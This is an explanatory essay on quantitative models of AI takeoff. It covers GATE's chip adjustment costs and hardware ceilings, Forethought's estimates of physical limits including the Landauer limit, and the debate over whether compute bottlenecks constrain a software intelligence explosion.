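By default, a is two years and χ is 4. The value of a is based on a sample of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production. Economists usually assume an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital. Erdil and colleagues used their judgment to choose a higher value for χ because the chip supply chain is unusually hard to expand.

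| Computing power added in a year | Actual cost ÷ ordinary cost |
|---|---|
| 10% of the stock | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.75 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 300% | 100 |

Expanding the stock more slowly reduces these costs but does not raise a physical limit. Quadrupling the stock in one year costs a hundred times the ordinary price. Growing it by 50% a year costs 3.75 times the ordinary price and would quadruple it in about three and a half years, ignoring failures.

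The formula also delays the benefit of better chips, because x measures computing power rather than the number of chips. Suppose a budget is just large enough to double the stock in a year. If hardware efficiency doubles, the same budget adds 128% of the stock instead of 100%. The rest of the gain arrives only as the stock grows. The formula probably overstates this delay for designs that existing factories can make.

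If chips stopped improving, more computing power could come only from spending more on them, so adjustment costs would matter more.

GATE also limits the total heat that computers can release. Usable computing power levels off at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP per year, which assumes chips at the CMOS limit using 1% of the energy that Earth radiates each year. That much energy is about a hundred times what humanity uses now. The limit has almost no effect before full automation. It would reduce even a stock of 10³⁴ FLOP per year, about a million times what the model starts with for running AI, by less than 0.01%.

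### Moving the ceiling by one order of magnitude

Suppose the hardware ceiling is 10²² instead of 10²³. That is roughly what the 16-bit limit implies, and so does the 4-bit limit if electricity stays at ten cents. Suppose also that hardware research spending rises tenfold to $1 trillion a year and stays there. Without a ceiling, hardware efficiency would grow by 38% a year. Leaving out the H^(−φ) term, which lowers all the figures somewhat, the equations give the following:

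| Years | Gain in hardware efficiency, ceiling 10²³ | Gain, ceiling 10²² | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25-fold | 22-fold | 12% |
| 20 | 260-fold | 180-fold | 32% |
| 30 | 1,400-fold | 690-fold | 50% |

After ten years, a dollar buys 12% less computing power under the lower ceiling. If the whole stock of chips and the largest training run shrink by the same proportion, effective training compute is 0.05 OOMs lower. Each OOM adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do, so that share is 0.8 points lower. After twenty years it is 2.5 points lower. The true effect could be smaller, because older chips were bought before most of the shortfall developed, or larger, because slightly lower output leaves less to invest.

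The lower ceiling would not prevent full automation either. Training compute has to grow by 8.3 OOMs. More efficient hardware could still supply 4 of these and software another 4, with the rest coming from more chips and from moving existing compute into training.

The ceiling has so little effect because chips improve slowly in GATE, even with heavy spending. They gain about 1.4 OOMs in the first ten years of this example, and most of the slowdown comes later. So the ceiling matters mainly after full automation, and Epoch AI warns that the model is likely to predict that period poorly. One reason is that the planner stops training AI once AI can do every human task.

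### What the simulations show

Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as "conditional forecasts", which depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own predictions. It considers the broad patterns more reliable than the numbers. The program that searches for the planner's best choices can fail to find them, so Epoch AI's earlier documentation recommends changing the parameters slightly to see whether a surprising result still appears.

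Some of GATE's results are hard to believe. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025 and that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027. They call the growth figure extremely unlikely. They also tested three changes that slow the economy but leave the hardware ceiling as it is: the planner undervalues research because its benefits spill over to others, the planner doubts that full automation is possible, and workers can't move to new tasks. With all three in place, growth still exceeds 30% a year around the time of full automation.

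The closest published test of hardware progress is in Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025). Even with modest returns to hardware and software research, the simulated economy acquires enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. This suggests that a lower hardware ceiling wouldn't prevent automation, since low returns slow hardware progress from the start, while a low ceiling has its main effect later. It is only indirect evidence because the test also changed the returns to software research. Epoch AI's list of the parameters that matter most in its experience includes the compute required for full automation, the gap between the start and end of automation, and the returns to hardware and software research, but not the hardware ceiling.

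### The reviews

Epoch AI published reviews of GATE by the economist Ben Golub and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Golub praises the physical limits and the rule that better software improves all chips, while better hardware improves only new ones. He writes that, to his knowledge, no earlier work had made this distinction, although Davidson's model also makes it. He considers some of the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asks for a clearer justification of the formulas.

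Golub also asks how the results would change if growth that now looks exponential were the early part of a logistic, or S-shaped, curve. GATE's efficiency curves already flatten, but they do so earlier than a logistic curve would. At 2 OOMs below the ceiling, a logistic curve still grows at 99% of its full rate, while GATE's rule allows only 40% if efficiency started 5 OOMs below the ceiling. With a logistic curve, the ceiling would therefore matter even less during automation, but progress would then stop more abruptly.

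Greenblatt is more critical in *Comments from Ryan*. He says GATE improves on earlier models' account of how money earned from AI pays for new chip factories. But he argues that it effectively ignores AI that works faster or better than people, which he calls a fatal flaw. He asks whether AI could greatly speed up the construction of chip factories, or bypass the existing supply chain with something like nanotechnology. The model's most aggressive preset was much slower than his own median forecast. He says he spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper.

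The equations support his complaint about research. For software efficiency to rise by 2 OOMs in a year, it would have to grow 6.6 times as fast as it does at the start. With λ at 0.14, that requires about 700,000 times the initial research budget, or about 30 times the world's annual output. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge the objection that GATE is too conservative about AI research. They explain that software can improve by several OOMs in a year only if the whole economy also grows at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000%, and conclude that GATE does not allow a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it.

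In GATE, factory construction never gets easier as AI improves. A user can reduce a from two years to one, the lowest value in the suggested range, which cuts the cost of doubling the stock in a year from 10 times the ordinary price to 3.75 times. But that setting stays fixed for the whole simulation.

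## Forethought's estimate of how far an intelligence explosion could go

Davidson's model and GATE each use a hardware ceiling as one input among many. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Forethought estimates only the ceilings, for all three feedback loops. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill published it as a rough research note and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. They measure everything in effective compute, with energy taking the place that money has in Davidson's product:

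effective compute per year = software efficiency × FLOP/J × joules used per year

Each loop raises one of the three factors, so the OOMs from the three loops add.

| Feedback loop | What it raises | Room to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Software | software efficiency | about 13 OOMs |
| Chip technology | FLOP/J | about 2 OOMs with current technology, about 6 near the Landauer limit |
| Chip production | joules used by AI chips | about 5 OOMs on Earth, about 14 with all the sun's energy |

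The evidence behind these numbers varies a lot. Astronomers have measured the sun's output, but nobody knows how good a learning algorithm can get.

### From the Landauer limit to operations per joule

The 2 OOMs for current technology come from the roughly 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues calculated for CMOS chips. Forethought derives the larger figure from the Landauer limit.

Erasing a bit takes energy because of entropy, as Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* explains. A logical operation that turns several possible input states into fewer output states lowers the computer's entropy, so the computer has to give off heat to compensate. At room temperature, the minimum heat per bit means that one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

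The next step is to estimate how many bits an operation erases. Quanta Magazine (2025) uses the example of 2 + 2 = 4: given only the 4, you can't tell whether the inputs were 2 and 2 or 1 and 3. An eight-bit operation takes in two eight-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses 8 bits. Forethought allows a little more for intermediate steps and rounds to 10:

3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J

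That is 3 million times the 10¹³ FLOP/J of current chips, an improvement of 6.5 OOMs. Forethought counts it as 6 OOMs in the totals.

Forethought doesn't name the chip behind the 10¹³, so this section repeats the comparison with two specific chips. According to Microsoft's 2026 announcement *Maia 200*, its AI chip performs just over 5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second within a 750-watt limit. That is 6.7 × 10¹² FLOP/J, which leaves 6.7 OOMs of headroom. Nvidia lists 17.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second for its Rubin GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives an unofficial power rating of 2,300 watts, which implies 7.6 × 10¹² FLOP/J and 6.6 OOMs of headroom. Forethought's starting value was therefore slightly too high for eight-bit arithmetic, even compared with chips released a year later.

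At 16 bits, Rubin achieves only 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP/J, about a quarter more than the 1.4 × 10¹² that Ho and colleagues give for the older H100. Nvidia designed Rubin mainly for smaller number formats, so this comparison understates Nvidia's progress. But it suggests much of the recent gain in advertised efficiency came from using fewer bits per number, and there aren't many bits left to remove.

### How many bits does an operation erase?

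Forethought's figure of 10 includes only the information lost between an operation's start and end. Ordinary logic circuits also lose information at intermediate steps. Ho and colleagues describe a four-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders, which needs about 300 transistors. Perhaps 30 of them switch in each operation, the low end of the paper's range of 30 to 3,000. Under its rule of scaling with the square of the number of bits, an eight-bit multiplier needs about four times as many transistors.

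A chip that erased only 10 bits per operation would therefore have to avoid erasing most of its intermediate results, which is a form of reversible computing. Forethought presents 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J as a limit for non-reversible computing, but conventional circuits would probably stay well below it. The table shows how much the choice of limit matters, starting from Maia 200.

| Bits erased per operation | Limit in FLOP/J | Headroom |
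|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.7 OOMs |
| 100 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 5.7 OOMs |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3.7 OOMs |
| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 OOMs |

The figure of a million erasures per operation comes from a comment in the online discussion of *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*. The commenter was trying to make sense of a claim that computers are only 3 OOMs from the limit. A PlayStation 5 performs about 10¹³ operations per second on 200 watts, which at the Landauer limit would be enough for about 10²³ erasures per second. To reduce this gap of 10 OOMs to 3, the commenter had to attribute one OOM to inefficiency and six to the conversion from operations to erasures, and doubted that one operation could need a million erasures. The doubt seems justified, because Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has at most about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs in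 a clock cycle, and typically only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in a cycle.

Storing a bit reliably also takes more than the minimum energy, because heat would often flip a bit stored with only the minimum. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 1 to 2 OOMs more energy, which conventional chips lose each time they switch. Even their most optimistic figure for transistors alone, 1.1 × 10¹⁸ four-bit operations per joule, is 27 times lower than Forethought's limit for eight-bit operations.

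Potapov (2026), in *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation*, points out that the Landauer limit assumes infinitely slow operation, and he develops a way to calculate the additional energy lost at realistic speeds.

Extreme cold doesn't get around the Landauer limit. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports a superconducting memory bit that operates at −269°C and uses an estimated five times the minimum energy. The limit is about 70 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, which cancels the advantage. Real refrigerators need far more. The result shows that a single bit can get close to the limit, but an AI chip also needs billions of connected parts.

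### Moving data

Forethought's calculation leaves out the energy needed to move data. Ho and colleagues estimate that the logic for a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6 picojoules, and reading one from external memory takes about 5. Reading an eight-bit number therefore takes about 40 picojoules, as much as Maia 200 uses for more than 250 eight-bit operations. Chips save energy by using each number many times after reading it.

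At 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, the same read would use as much energy as a billion operations. Making arithmetic that efficient would hardly improve the whole computer unless memory and wiring improved by a similar factor. The Landauer limit doesn't rule this out, because it applies to erasing a bit, not moving it. But progress on wires has been slow. *Landauer Limit and Reversible Computation*, a set of University of Cambridge course notes, describes their capacitance (the charge they hold at a given voltage) as the main obstacle.

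In a passage reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), the AI researcher Tim Dettmers argues that most people who think about superintelligence and hardware improvements treat them as abstract ideas, when in fact "computation is physical". He wasn't writing about Forethought's note, but his criticism fairly applies to its Landauer calculation, which leaves out wires, memory and clock speed.

FLOP/J can also understate progress. Nvidia projects that a rack of Rubin chips will produce up to ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text language models generate) per megawatt as the previous rack, partly by moving data faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that compares chips by memory and communication as well as operations per second.

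### Reversible computing

A computer that erased less information could exceed 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. Quanta Magazine traces the idea to Landauer, who wondered whether a machine could avoid the heat by never deleting data. Such a machine would soon fill its memory with a record of every operation. The standard solution is to save the answer and then run the calculation backwards, which returns the rest of the memory to its starting state without erasing anything.

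The circuits also have to recover the energy they use for switching. Adiabatic circuits do this by charging and discharging slowly, so most of the energy flows back to the supply. Ho and colleagues point out that this would require substantially redesigned devices. Companies working on the problem include Vaire Computing, the subject of a September 2026 MIT Technology Review article that Newsroom America summarizes.

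Forethought gives no ceiling for reversible computing, but its low speed is a bigger problem for takeoff. A reversible chip does less work per second because it switches slowly and has to run calculations backwards. Suppose one costs as much as a normal chip, runs at half the speed and uses a hundredth of the energy per operation. Chips now cost roughly fifteen times as much as the electricity they use, so each operation would be almost twice as expensive. The same chip would be very attractive if factories were plentiful and power was scarce. Reversible computing is therefore likely to matter only late in an intelligence explosion, unless its speed penalty turns out to be small.

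### Energy for more chips

Forethought bases its limit on chip production on the energy available to run the chips. Data centers use 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10–20% of that, so AI chips use 0.1–0.3%. Forethought supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold, to 10–30%, and that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses today. Together these allow growth by a factor of 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 5. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would raise the limit by a further factor of a billion, or 9 orders of magnitude.

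The Earth-based figure is extreme. Ho and colleagues put the world's primary energy consumption in 2021 at 5 × 10²⁰ joules, and three thousand times that is more than a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches the planet in a year. AI's share would be 300 to 900 times humanity's present energy use, or three to nine times the limit that GATE sets because of waste heat. GATE's limit may be too strict for solar power, though, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway.

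Much less energy would still support an enormous amount of computation. Ho and colleagues calculate that CMOS chips at their 16-bit limit could perform about 10³⁵ FLOP in a year on the world's 2021 energy consumption. That is roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4, and it needs no new kind of chip. A lack of factories, materials or permission to build could limit chip production much sooner than a lack of energy.

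### Where the 13 OOMs of software come from

For its software estimate, Forethought takes thirty years of human learning to require 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as in GATE, assuming that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Forethought also assumes that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ FLOP, extrapolating from the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that each of GPT-6's computations would be as useful as one of the brain's. GPT-6 would then be 5 OOMs less efficient at learning than a person. Forethought adds 4–12 OOMs for improvements beyond the brain, for a total of 9–17 OOMs, with a midpoint of 13.

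The training figure of 10²⁹ FLOP for GPT-6 was almost certainly too high. Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*). Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects that a Microsoft site could do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so even that site would need almost two years to perform 10²⁹. OpenAI released its GPT-6 models in 2026, so they almost certainly used far less. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the largest planned sites could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

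A smaller training run doesn't necessarily mean less headroom, because the calculation assumes that the AI matches people. If GPT-6 falls short of that, it is further behind human learning than the difference in FLOP suggests. Davidson and Houlden later replaced GPT-6 with the first AI that can automate AI research. They assume training it takes 10²⁸ FLOP, which puts it 4 OOMs behind human learning, and they widen this to 2–6 OOMs because both the training figure and the brain estimate are uncertain.

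### How far beyond the brain?

Davidson and Houlden also list the improvements that could take learning beyond the brain's efficiency.

| Possible improvement | Estimated gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 times | The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but sees only about 10⁹ data points |
| More relevant data | at least 3 to 10 times | Experts spend little of their lives studying their own field |
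| Better data | 3 to 300 times | AI could prepare much better teaching material |
| Freedom from biological constraints | 3 to 100 times | Brain signals are slow, and synapses learn only from their neighbors |
| Combining the best human genes | 3 to 10 times | People differ widely in ability |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times | Evolution searches blindly |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times | AI systems could share more than words |

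The largest item applies the Chinchilla rule, under which a language model learns most efficiently from about 20 tokens of text per parameter. By that standard the brain gets far too little data for its size. But Davidson and Houlden count one data point per second of life, and a second of sight and sound arguably contains many more. They acknowledge that the best ratio for a brain might be completely different.

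The low ends of these ranges multiply to 4 OOMs and the high ends to 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because it seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap. Replacing the original 4–12 range with 4–10 lowers the midpoint of Forethought's software estimate from 13 to 12.

In the online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, one critic asked why better learning algorithms should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain the answer. Davidson agreed that this estimate is "especially ungrounded". He had interviewed people with relevant expertise, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. He still thinks the estimates provide some evidence, because the interviews might have turned up no large improvements.

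Davidson and Houlden cite an Epoch AI finding that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs in three years, and they know of no gain much larger than that. Another commenter replied that this measures how little compute developers need to reach a fixed ability, whereas the 4–10 OOMs concern how much more ability the same compute could produce. The first kind of progress must run out sooner, because no algorithm could train a capable AI with almost no computation. Davidson accepted that this distinction weakens the case against large gains. The distinction also leaves hardly any data to test the estimate against.

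Data is another difficulty. A commenter argued that much recent progress came from using text already on the internet, a gain that more AI researchers could not repeat. Davidson called inattention to data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model and of most thinking about intelligence explosions. AI might produce better-targeted training material than the internet offers, but nobody has shown that this could supply several OOMs.

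Software gains of 12 OOMs are therefore possible but poorly supported. They are 8 OOMs above GATE's default of 4, and that difference is larger than the gap in energy efficiency between current chips and the Landauer limit.

### Three kinds of explosion

Forethought adds the ceilings together to estimate how far three kinds of intelligence explosion could go. In a software explosion, which may or may not be possible, better algorithms alone make progress rapid and accelerating. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI to improve chip technology, and a full-stack explosion needs AI to speed up chip production as well.

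| Kind of explosion | Forethought's total | With 12 OOMs of software |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 OOMs | 12 OOMs |
| AI-technology | 19 OOMs | 18 OOMs |
| Full-stack, energy from Earth | 24 OOMs | 23 OOMs |
| Full-stack, all the sun's energy | 33 OOMs | 32 OOMs |

If chips never move beyond CMOS, every total except the first falls by 4 OOMs. The totals also combine gains measured from different starting points, since the chip figures start from early 2025 technology and the software figure starts from a future AI. Some of the possible chip gains will already have been made by the time that AI exists, though only a fraction of an OOM at recent rates of improvement.

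Such totals are hard to translate into practical terms. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that 6 OOMs, half the software budget, would yield a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. On that estimate, 30,000 AI researchers working at 30 times human speed would become 30 million working at 120 times human speed. Nobody has a comparable basis for interpreting 20 or 30 OOMs.

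### Why the totals give no speed

None of these calculations includes a rate of progress, so the same ceiling is compatible with a very fast or a very slow takeoff. For example, chip production would have to double about 17 times to grow by 5 OOMs and reach the Earth-based limit. *The industrial explosion*, a later Forethought essay, tentatively suggests that robots could double in number in about a year with current physical technology and abundant AI labor. If chip production grew at that pace, it would reach the limit in about 17 years. It would take about 17 months if production doubled every month, and about 170 years if it doubled every ten years.

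Progress could also slow long before reaching a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden's central case has 11 OOMs of software headroom and returns to research of 1.2, so under their straight-line rule, acceleration would end after less than 2 OOMs. Chip technology starts with much higher returns. If Davidson's estimates for FLOP/$ also apply to FLOP/J, the chip technology loop would stop accelerating after about 1.7 OOMs with a CMOS ceiling, or 4.7 with Forethought's Landauer ceiling. Forethought also sets aside regulation and other human constraints, any of which could end progress sooner.

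A higher ceiling mainly raises the chance of a very large explosion. Davidson tested this for software by raising the upper bound on gains beyond the brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. This hardly changed the probability of fitting more than three years of progress into one year, but it raised the probability of fitting in more than ten years from around 15% to around 25%.

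## A software-only explosion on a fixed stock of chips

Forethought's estimates leave room for 12 or 13 OOMs of progress in software. If AI could make much of that progress on existing chips, limits on hardware efficiency would hardly affect takeoff. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines this possibility with a thought experiment. A developer builds AI that can do all the work of AI research, and the developer's stock of chips stays fixed from then on. All further progress has to come from the AI improving the algorithms it runs on.

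With a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if r for software exceeds 1. Developers will keep buying chips, but Davidson explains in the *Takeoff speeds report* that the assumption is still useful if software improves far faster than the stock grows, because the stock then barely changes during the period that matters.

### Davidson's 2023 estimate

The Full Takeoff Model uses r = 1.25 for software. In an appendix, Davidson separately estimates r for the period when AI does all the research. He starts with image recognition, where OpenAI had found that the computation needed to run a classifier at a fixed level of performance on ImageNet, a standard test, fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. Efficiency therefore grew by about 55% a year. The number of computer vision researchers grew by about 19% a year, and dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in researchers gives r = 2.9.

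Davidson then considers four objections, three of which lower the figure.

| Objection | Correction | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Research on ImageNet probably grew faster than computer vision as a whole | growth of research raised from 19% to 25% a year | 2.2 |
| Algorithms had just begun to use much more computation, so easy gains were available | none | 2.2 |
| Before 2012, researchers had little reason to save computation | a quarter of the gains discounted as a one-off | 1.7 |
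| Returns will have fallen by the time AI does all the research | r cut by a third | 1.1 |

Davidson makes no correction for the easy gains because his model already assumes that each improvement is harder to find than the last. The first AI able to do all the research would probably also use more computation than earlier systems, so it would have easy gains of its own. The final correction is a guess, and he accepts that a cut of a half or two-thirds would also be reasonable. Either would put r below 1. He put the chance of an explosion driven only by efficiency at about 50%.

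Better algorithms can also make AI more capable, which these data leave out. Davidson cites work by Andy Jones on AI that plays the board game Hex, in which ten times as much training computation let the AI reach the same result with a fifteenth of the computation when playing. In a simple model with a similar trade-off, r for training efficiency adds to r for running efficiency, and progress accelerates if the sum exceeds 1. After similar corrections, the ImageNet data give about 1.2 for training and 1.1 for running. Based on this and other evidence, Davidson raised his guess for r to about 3 and for the chance of an explosion to 85%.

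Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and they had more of it every year in the period Davidson's data cover. He guessed that holding the stock of chips fixed would cut r from 3 to 2 and the chance of an explosion from 85% to 70%. It would also shorten the explosion, measured up to the point where doublings start to slow down, from about 5 orders of magnitude to 2 or 3.

Some new algorithms may also work well only because they suit larger amounts of computation than anyone had used before. A comparison of chess programs from 1998 and 2021 gave mixed evidence for this. The newer program matched the older one with about 100 times less computation at the old hardware scale and about 500 times less at the new one, which suggests that algorithmic progress depended on hardware. But the newer program's lead in playing strength was slightly smaller at the new scale. Davidson lowered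 the chance a little further, to 65%.

An explosion of 2.5 OOMs would let the same chips do about 300 times as much useful cognitive work.

### Lower estimates in 2025

Eth and Davidson replaced the ImageNet calculation with a more careful analysis by Epoch AI, which estimated r for computer vision at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Efficiency doubled every nine months in these data, faster than in OpenAI's, so the lower r must come from faster growth in research effort. Epoch AI measured that effort by counting the people who published papers on computer vision and deep learning. An r of 1.4 implies that research effort doubled roughly every 13 months. At the 25% annual growth Davidson had assumed, doubling would take almost three years.

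Other kinds of software give very different results. Epoch AI's central estimates of r are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson also allow for improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and for gains in capability, each of which might double r. They arrive at a range of 1 to 4, then halve it to 0.5 to 2 because the stock of chips is fixed. They put the chance of a software explosion at 30–60%.

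Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r from the same month is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop accelerates by itself at about 50%. Two changes explain most of the drop in r from 2023. The value before adjusting for fixed chips was about 3 in the 2023 estimate and between 1 and 4 in the 2025 one, and the adjustment then reduced r by a third in 2023 and by half in 2025.

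With r = 1.2, acceleration would end early, but progress could continue well beyond that point. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports Davidson's 2025 view that one year would most likely bring three years' worth of AI progress, and possibly ten. The number of AI workers that a given stock of chips can run has been rising more than threefold a year. At that rate, three years of progress in one year would turn 10 million AI workers into about 270 million, and they would also be smarter.

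Much of this speed would come from the sudden increase in the number of researchers, which doesn't require r to exceed 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. AI improves by 30 doublings in the first year, compared with about six a year at the time they wrote. That is about five years of progress in one, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress drops to about 1.5 years' worth in the second year and one year's worth in the third. A forecast for the first year can therefore depend more on the initial pace than on whether r exceeds 1.

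Training could also slow the loop, since each new generation of AI may need a training run lasting months. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten these runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the previous one, all the runs together take no more than 20 months, however many there are. If each takes 75% as long, the limit is eight months. On this assumption, training delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it, though efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve the AI.

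### What a compute bottleneck means

All these estimates divide software progress by growth in research effort, usually measured by the number of researchers. But those researchers also had more computing power every year, and it may deserve some of the credit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, separate the two with a CES function, the same type that Davidson uses for equipment in hardware research:

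F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the number of researchers, human or AI, and F is the resulting research effort. The weight γ sets how much compute contributes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. Davidson uses ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1.

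Suppose γ is 0.5, K and L both start at 1, and K stays fixed. If σ is 2, the inputs are substitutes and the function becomes

F = (0.5 × √K + 0.5 × √L)²

A hundred times as many researchers then produce 30 times as much research, and 10,000 times as many produce 2,550 times as much. More researchers always help a lot, because they can choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones.

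If σ is 0.5, the inputs are complements:

F = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

Now a hundred times as many researchers produce only 1.98 times as much research, and no number of researchers can double the original output. They have plenty of ideas but must wait for the computing power to test them.

Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for explosive growth on fixed chips in each case. If σ is above 1, the condition is r > 1, as in the simple model. If σ is 1, only the researchers' share of the returns counts, so the condition is r × (1 − γ) > 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

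### Two answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how labs had responded to changing prices. They assembled 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database, and compute prices from the cost of renting GPUs. Wages come from company accounts where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. They then fitted the equation

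ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and labs used far more of it per employee. The fitted σ is 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

This calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. If researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the best available, each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford:

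E = x × compute for research ÷ compute for training

Here x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, x is 1,000. In this version, the price of an experiment has risen faster than wages, yet labs have spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, as they would if experiments and researchers were complements. The fitted σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

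| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, whereas 2.58 is above it. The standard error of the 0.89 estimate is about 0.1, so the true value could be 1 or slightly more. The raw-compute result therefore depends on how one calculates the price of compute.

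A more serious weakness of the frontier-experiment result is that the labs don't publish how much compute they use for research. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every lab in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so the estimate of σ reflects only how staff numbers moved with prices and model size. They warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

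The data therefore don't settle whether compute and researchers are substitutes, but they show that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to get larger as the best models do.

### The argument over the bottleneck

Epoch AI has argued that if compute and researchers are complements, a shortage of compute would eventually stop a software-driven acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example with ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83), in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

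A 30-fold speedup would still fit a year of progress into 12 days. But it would be difficult to reach, because with equal weights on compute and researchers, having 1,000 times as many researchers speeds up research only 10-fold. Progress would then slow as ideas get harder to find, even if research effort stayed near its maximum.

The maximum also depends heavily on how scarce compute is today. When today's inputs are both set to 1, it equals γ^(1/ρ), where γ is the weight on compute. With ρ = −0.2, the maximum is 32 if γ is 0.5, about 400 if γ is 0.3, and about 6 if γ is 0.7. There is no particular reason to expect equal weights. If the two inputs are complements and compute has grown faster than staff, the weight on compute should have fallen over time, which would raise the maximum.

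The case against an explosion doesn't need σ to be below 1. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, one calculation sets σ to 1 and gives compute a weight of about two-thirds. Its growth rates are equivalent to 3.7-fold a year for compute, 2.3-fold for researchers and threefold for software efficiency. These rates imply an r of about 1.3 if researchers are the only input counted, but 0.96 if compute is counted too. On fixed chips, only the researchers' one-third share of the 0.96 would remain, giving an r of about 0.32, far below the threshold.

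Davidson's main reply is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he imagines that each doubling of efficiency requires twice as many experiments as the one before. Each experiment would need half as much compute, so the total compute per doubling would stay the same. Compute would block an efficiency-driven explosion only if the number of experiments grew faster than this, which he thinks is unlikely.

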